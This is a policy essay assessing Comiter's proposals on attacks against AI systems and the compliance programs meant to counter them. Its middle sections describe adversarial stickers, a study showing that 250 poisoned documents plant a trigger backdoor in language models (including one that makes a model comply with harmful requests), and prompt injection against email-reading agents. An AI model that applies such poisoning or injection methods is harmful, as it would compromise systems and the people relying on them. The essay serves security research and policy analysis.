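Memory can't be the whole explanation, because all the attacks failed on the one car without it and both successes came on a car that had it. Another likely reason is that the researchers designed their patterns without feedback from the cars. McAfee's team could watch the dashboard display and adjust the stickers, and a determined attacker could rent the target model and do the same. The low success rate shows that published attacks don't work on cars in general, but a particular model can still be very vulnerable, as it was in the two reliable successes.

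### Easier ways to do the same harm

Even if a sticker reliably fooled self-driving cars, an attacker would have simpler ways to make them miss a stop sign. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that the attacker can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Either method works in any light and from any angle, and neither takes any knowledge of machine learning. Wind also blows signs down, so designers must already make a self-driving car safe at an intersection where the sign is missing. The same precautions should help against an altered sign, although a false speed limit is somewhat worse than no sign because it gives the car a wrong instruction.

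They make a similar point about the patterned glasses that fool face recognition, which Comiter also uses as an example. At a checkpoint with a human guard, an attacker would do better with a good prosthetic disguise, which could also fool the guard.

The best argument for using stickers is that they are harder to notice. Drivers notice a fallen sign and may report it, but they can still read a stop sign with a few stickers on it, and it could stay up for weeks. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack may last longer and be easier to deny, but they found no real system that an attacker could fool only with an undetectable change. Concealment would also matter less if the attack caused mass crashes, since investigators would soon examine the signs. Putting tape on signs also scales no better than covering them with bags, because someone has to walk to every intersection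 either way.

The comparison is different for digital targets, because an attacker can send the same file to many systems at almost no cost. Gilmer and colleagues describe attackers who already do this kind of work. People who illegally stream boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen to get past copyright detection, and their viewers tolerate the altered picture. Spammers build images from scratch to evade filters, and malware authors rewrite their programs. These examples support Comiter's decision to put content filters first among the exposed areas, but not his emphasis on invisible changes, which these attackers rarely need.

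AI agents that read email or web pages meet all the conditions for a threat. Strangers can write text that these agents will read, a thief has a clear reason to redirect an agent that handles money or private files, and writing a deceptive message requires no optimization. The real attacks that OpenAI likened to social engineering fit this pattern.

### The cost of poisoning a large model

Poisoning a large language model used to look impractical because it seemed to require planting so much data. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. A model with 13 billion parameters might learn from 260 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. To control 0.1% of them, the attacker would need to plant 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

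In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. With 250 of these documents in the training data, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents worked on the largest models even though those models had seen more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the poison made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

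The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it without further training. Gibberish by itself is only a nuisance, but they also tested a more dangerous backdoor in fine-tuning, the later stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. In that test, the trigger made Meta's Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and much less on their share of the data. But fine-tuning data often comes from a company's own contractors, and Souly and colleagues note that researchers know less about how an attacker would gain access to it.

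The study measured how much poisoned data an attack needs once the attacker's documents are in the training set, not how hard it is to get them there. Developers' filters might remove some of the documents, and later training may weaken a backdoor. In a separate test on a model with 6.9 billion parameters, a trigger that switched the output from English to German slowly lost its effect as training continued on clean data. Even so, the result means that developers cannot rely on a larger training set alone to dilute the poison.

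### Military systems

In war, the enemy has an obvious motive to make an AI system fail, and has money and specialists. Comiter expects the risk from captured equipment to grow as more drones and weapons carry their own models, because battlefield networks are too slow to send everything to a distant data center. The military's shared datasets may also be easier to steal if many outside workers prepare them, because such workers are hard to supervise.

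Some attacks don't require stealing data or a model. If a military trains a classifier on the radar signatures of enemy aircraft, the enemy can build a similar dataset from its own planes. Comiter also expects a careful enemy to save an attack for a decisive moment, so that the system seems to work well until then. He suggests watching for break-ins where data and models are stored, and investigating whenever performance drops unexpectedly.

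The argument is plausible, but little direct evidence supports it. DARPA wrote in *SABER*, a description of a program to test military AI, that nobody had practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings and that the risks to battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". The agency explained in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that most demonstrations had taken place in laboratories, where researchers control the data and can see inside the model.

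SABER followed an earlier DARPA program called GARD, which aimed to develop defenses against broad classes of attack. DARPA observed in its program summary, *GARD*, that existing defenses tended to work only against particular attacks. The program produced useful results but fell well short of a general solution. Its researchers created a collection of photographs for studying physical patches, a set of deliberately typical defenses for practicing attacks, and a testbed called Armory, where researchers can try a defense against known attacks and then vary the scenario to see whether it still holds (DARPA 2021). As the program wound down in 2024, DARPA official Matt Turek said that it had built state-of-the-art defenses and passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024).

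DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes a plan to assemble a "red team", a group that plays the enemy, and have it attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft in realistic exercises over 24 months. The agency said it would give the attackers different amounts of information to measure how much access matters. The attackers would also have to consider several sensors at once, because the ground vehicle carries cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and the aircraft carries color and thermal cameras. A printed pattern that fools a color camera may not affect lidar or a thermal camera.

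By 2026 the US Army was also planning to use AI agents to defend its networks. Lawrence (2026), in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, reported that one task force had mapped out an entire cyber protection team of agents. In *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026), he quoted an Army official who worried about having "a bunch of agents roaming around" with weaknesses: "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed." The concern is reasonable, because an agent examining an intrusion may have to read text the intruder wrote.

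### Whether to disclose a flaw or exploit it

Comiter suggests that the United States could use attacks on AI systems as weapons, much as armed forces jam radar. He expects this to weaken the automated systems that China and other rivals are building and to teach American forces how to protect their own.

A government that finds an ordinary software flaw must choose between telling the owner, who can then patch it, and keeping it secret for later use. Secrecy is risky because someone else may find or steal the flaw. The National Security Agency kept secret a tool called EternalBlue, which exploited such a flaw, and attackers later used it in the destructive WannaCry and NotPetya attacks. Comiter argues that this dilemma does not arise with AI, because everyone already knows that the systems are vulnerable and nobody can patch them. In his view, a warning would achieve nothing, and rivals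 will exploit the weakness whatever the United States does. He makes an exception for an attack that a rival could not have devised alone, because the rival might copy it and use it against similar American or allied systems.

This argument treats a general weakness and a particular attack as the same thing. It was public knowledge in 2019 that image classifiers can be fooled, but few people knew that a strip of tape made one widely used camera read 35 as 85. McAfee told Tesla and Mobileye about the problem at least 90 days before publishing. Neither company planned to fix the existing cameras, which fits Comiter's view, but Mobileye said that its newer versions handled these cases. A warning is still useful to owners who can't repair a model, because they may be able to retrain it, add a second sensor, limit what the system may do or take it out of service. Comiter recommends retraining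 or shutting down compromised military systems, and his claim that offensive work would help "harden" American systems assumes that hardening is possible.

His exception is also wider than he suggests. Attacks are easiest to develop against a model that the attacker owns or can closely imitate, but those attacks are also the most likely to work against the attacker's own side. If both sides build on the same public model, an enemy who recovers a patterned panel from the battlefield can photograph it and print more. The poor results on commercial cars suggest that the danger is smaller when the two sides' systems differ, but then the attack is harder to develop unless someone has stolen or captured the enemy's model.

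The case for exploiting the flaw rather than disclosing it is strongest when a government has stolen or captured an enemy model that resembles nothing its own side uses. But no government would warn an enemy about a bug in the enemy's missile software either, even though the enemy could patch it. Governments have a duty to disclose when allies, companies or the public depend on the same system, and those users can still act on a warning to protect themselves when no patch exists.

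## The proposed compliance programs and their influence on policy

Even if nobody can repair a vulnerable model, its owner can still guard it, prepare for an attack and decide where to use it. Comiter's main recommendation is to make owners do these things through "AI security compliance" programs. He bases these programs on PCI, the security rules for businesses that handle payment card data. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organization RAND, describes PCI as 12 requirements with detailed instructions on matters such as network access and testing. An industry council writes the rules, which cover merchants, banks and payment processors.

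### What an organization would have to do

Comiter divides the program into planning, implementation and mitigation. Planning begins with an "AI suitability test", in which an organization decides how much AI, if any, an application should use. The organization then reviews each dataset, asking whether an adversary knew about or could have influenced its collection, how staff prepared the data, and what might be wrong or missing. In critical applications, it would share data only as an exception, with a sound written justification. Comiter acknowledges that this conflicts with a federal research strategy under which agencies were to share data openly.

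During implementation, the organization protects its datasets, models and technical settings much as it protects passwords. Devices that carry a model should be hard to examine for anyone who captures or buys them. The organization also watches for break-ins and for users who seem to be preparing an attack. Such preparation can be hard to recognize, because someone who sends a content filter the same image a hundred times may be a developer testing new software or an attacker looking for a version that gets through.

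Mitigation requires a response plan written in advance. If someone altered a road sign, police officers would go to the intersection at once, as they do for a broken traffic light. A social network would have people ready to review content when its filter failed. Comiter cites the video of the 2019 mosque attack in New Zealand. Facebook's algorithms blocked 1.2 million of 1.5 million known uploads, and the company had to find the other 300,000 by additional methods. Organizations would also keep a map of which AI systems share datasets, models or tools. If a thief stole one dataset, administrators could see immediately which other systems were at risk.

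Apart from the suitability test, most of the program is ordinary security practice applied to new kinds of files. That makes it easier to adopt, but much of it does little to stop input attacks.

### Who would have to comply

Compliance would be mandatory for government uses of AI and for companies that sell AI to the government. Agencies could apply for a waiver if a successful attack would have no effect. Other private uses would have to comply only if an attack could seriously harm society or public safety. Comiter suggests that the Department of Justice oversee police forces, using its grants as leverage, and that the Department of Transportation or its road safety agency oversee self-driving cars. The Federal Trade Commission could cover other consumer products, and Congress could add the requirement to any new law on social networks.

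Since nobody can prevent every attack, Comiter would hold companies to a standard of reasonable, good-faith effort. After an attack, regulators might be more lenient with a company that had made an honest attempt at the suitability test than with one that had ignored it. Organizations would also have to test systems already in use and promptly update any that were too vulnerable, taking some offline in the meantime.

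For the military, Comiter chose the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), where he later worked, because it centrally controlled significant military AI projects. Some of its staff took the problem seriously. Siva Kumar and Anderson, in *AI SECURITY*, an excerpt from their 2023 book on attacks against machine learning, recount that Jane Pinelis, who led the center's testing, had been pressing the Pentagon to do more to defend its AI systems. But the JAIC existed to speed up the military's adoption of AI, so it was an awkward choice for deciding when not to use it.

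The Pentagon merged the JAIC into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in 2022. Promoting AI is still a large part of the office's job, so any compliance program there would face the same conflict. Stanley (2026), in testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, said that the department's January 2026 strategy sets out how the office will integrate AI across warfighting, intelligence and enterprise functions.

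### Working through the suitability test

The test covers five questions: what value the AI system adds, how easily someone could attack it, how much damage an attack would do, what the organization would lose by not using AI, and whether there are alternatives. Comiter gives no formula for combining the answers, and he advises organizations to consult outsiders such as academics and law enforcement. The result can range from full autonomy for the AI system to no AI at all.

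Comiter's worked example is a social network's filter for extremist content, which is valuable but easy to attack. He argues that an attack would at worst make the filter ineffective, which is no worse than not having one. Perhaps no other method could handle the volume of posts. He concludes that the network should use AI, with regular manual checks to detect attacks and more human review when it finds one.

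Comiter is more doubtful about the military system that identifies enemy aircraft by radar. The enemy can build a similar dataset from its own planes, so he concludes that AI may not suit this task. But the filter is also easy to attack, so ease of attack alone can't explain why one system passes and the other may not. The difference would have to come from the damage, since a misidentified aircraft could get people killed, and from the alternatives, such as trained radar operators. Comiter doesn't work through either question for the aircraft system.

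His claim that a defeated filter is no worse than none is also doubtful, because a company may cut back its other defenses once it has a filter. Suppose that users post 1,000 extremist videos a day and that human reviewers alone would remove 400. The company installs a filter that removes 900 and keeps only enough reviewers to remove the other 100. If an attacker then defeats the filter completely, the company removes 100 videos a day, 300 fewer than if it had never installed the filter, and it may not notice the failure for some time.

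An attacker could also turn the filter against legitimate posts. By poisoning its training data, someone might teach it to block news reports about a particular massacre or posts by a political opponent, a danger that a network with no filter doesn't face. Filters can still be worth using, given how much content people would otherwise have to review, but the test should compare a defeated system with what the organization would have done instead, and the network should keep enough reviewers to cope with a failure. Comiter seems unsure how much damage to expect, because he elsewhere lists content filters among the high-risk private uses that should face mandatory compliance.

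Many of Comiter's answers fall between full automation and no AI, with a person supervising the system. Pupillo, Fantin and colleagues (2021) describe a "half-automation problem" with such arrangements in their task force report for the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity*. When a system does nearly all the work, its operators tend to stop paying attention and rely on it as if it were fully automated. They cite simulator studies in which professional truck drivers took back control well when they had enough warning and the situation wasn't critical. An attack may give no warning, so an organization that relies on human oversight should test whether its staff catch failures.

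### Secrecy and its costs

Comiter concedes that his program conflicts with efforts to make AI fair. Researchers often check for bias by examining a system's data, model and outputs, but publishing these also helps attackers. His example is software used in setting bail, which needs to be both fair and secure. He suggests letting a trusted third party audit such systems privately. An auditor with full access could measure whether the software makes more mistakes about one group of defendants than another. But defendants and independent researchers would have to trust the auditor's choice of tests, whereas publication would let them run their own.

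It may also be hard to protect both a model and its data. Brookings' *How to improve cybersecurity for artificial intelligence*, a 2020 policy brief, describes research showing that models built to resist adversarial inputs and poisoning often reveal more about the individual examples they were trained on. Protecting a model against such leaks can make it easier to fool. An organization might have to decide which attack is the greater concern, a choice that Comiter's checklist doesn't mention.

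Hiding the data helps little if an attacker can gather similar data and build a copy of the model, as in the aircraft example. Secrecy helps most when the data are rare or expensive to collect, and much less when they are photographs of road signs. Controls on who can change the data help in both cases, because they make poisoning harder even when the data are public. A sensible version of the program would therefore restrict changes to every important dataset but restrict access only to those that are hard to imitate.

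### Whether compliance would improve security

A security expert interviewed by Mitch and colleagues warned that organizations may assume they are secure because they have completed the steps a compliance program requires. PCI has had this problem. Independent tests found that some of the scanning tools used to check businesses missed known vulnerabilities, so businesses with serious weaknesses sometimes received certificates.

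Self-reporting has a poor record too. The Pentagon at first let contractors vouch for their own compliance with its cybersecurity rules. In 2019 its auditors examined a sample of contractors and found basic failures, including missing multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. Many contractors must now pass an independent assessment. Comiter's program could fail in the same way, because organizations would judge for themselves whether the AI systems they want to use are suitable. He expects organizations to justify their answers if an auditor asks, but he doesn't say who would audit them or how often.

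PCI is also an imperfect model for AI because content filters, cars and weapons that use AI have little in common. According to Mitch and colleagues, detailed, uniform rules work for payment cards because the businesses handle similar data in similar settings. Comiter would let regulators tailor the program to each industry, which makes it more like the former US security rules for chemical plants. Those rules set 18 goals and let each plant propose its own way of meeting them, subject to government review.

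Flexible rules need expert reviewers, who may be scarce. US health-privacy rules cover more than a million organizations, and at one point the government had 60 people to investigate violations. Rules can also go out of date. The chemical program went more than a decade without a review of its cybersecurity guidance, and its legal authority expired in 2023. A similar delay in AI would have left regulators in 2026 using guidance written before prompt injection existed.

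Mitch and colleagues compare four ways of improving security at companies that develop the most advanced AI:

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High | High |
| Authorization to supply federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
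| Voluntary cooperation with government | Low | Low | Low |

Comiter's proposal combines government enforcement for high-risk private uses with a condition for selling to the government. He borrowed PCI, which is closest to the industry-run approach, and gave regulators the power to enforce it. Mitch and colleagues' ratings support that change if attacks are dangerous enough to justify the cost, but the ratings are the researchers' judgments. They had too little public data on security outcomes to say which of the existing programs they studied worked best. They also concentrate on protecting developers from theft, misuse and sabotage, so their ratings are little evidence of whether any of these approaches would stop input attacks.

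### Use of the report by later policy groups

The clearest evidence of Comiter's influence is the May 2021 report of the CEPS task force, whose members included 17 private organizations and eight EU institutions. In it, Pupillo and colleagues quote him on how cheap computing power helps attackers, credit him for their account of input and poisoning attacks, and reproduce two of his diagrams. They also repeat his mistaken claim that a piece of white tape can turn a stop sign into a green light.

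They draw on Comiter's policy proposals too. They credit him with the compliance program and the suitability test, and they recommend a test built on the same five questions. They also recommend attack response plans, maps of shared vulnerabilities and audits by a trusted third party. Some members objected in footnotes that requiring a suitability test for every AI system would stifle innovation, and that the technology for detecting attacks might not be mature enough. Comiter's version partly answers the first objection because it makes compliance optional for low-risk private uses.

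This shows that a group advising European policymakers read his report and adopted several of its ideas, but not that he influenced EU law. The European Commission published its draft AI Act on April 21, 2021, before the CEPS report came out, and the draft already required protection against data poisoning and adversarial examples. EU institutions had taken part in the task force since 2019, so some officials may have come across his ideas earlier.

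In the United States, similar proposals appeared without credit to Comiter. The Brookings brief, which doesn't cite him in any of its 11 notes, suggests that governments require security certification for the AI they buy and use. It also suggests making developers liable for damage if they fail to meet security standards and someone then compromises their systems, which goes further than Comiter does.

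The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body that Congress created in 2018, addressed some of the same problems in its 2021 final report. The opening chapter, *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, recommends a national framework for protecting government AI and teams that would attack the government's own systems to find weaknesses. None of the chapter's 31 notes cites Comiter. A later chapter, *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, discusses how much confidence in a machine is enough in a given situation, which is close to the purpose of Comiter's suitability test. The commission and Comiter could easily have reached these ideas separately, since both were responding to the same research.

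The commission had more direct access to people in power than Comiter did, and many of its recommendations became law. Even so, Siva Kumar and Anderson wrote in 2023 that agencies had adopted AI as the commission urged, but that very few government or commercial organizations had invested in securing it.

### The rules that governments adopted

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, comes close to Comiter's idea of mandatory security for high-risk uses. Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to exploit vulnerabilities and change the systems' behavior. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned data, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as policing and hiring.

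The EU AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, and its list of high-risk uses doesn't include content filters, although Comiter put both among his most urgent concerns. Article 15 sets requirements for systems that someone has already decided to build, whereas his program would start with a decision about whether to use AI at all.

Comiter's idea of using government purchasing power has a parallel in the US defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. The act directs the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires and to apply that framework to contractors. Other measures are voluntary or still only guidance. The United Kingdom published a voluntary code of practice for AI cybersecurity in January 2025, and the European standards body ETSI issued a technical specification based on it that April. In August 2025, NIST proposed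 "overlays" that adapt its existing catalog of security controls to AI systems.

These measures resemble parts of Comiter's program, but this is weak evidence that he influenced them. Researchers had studied poisoning and adversarial examples for years before 2019, and governments were already using procurement rules to improve the security of ordinary software.
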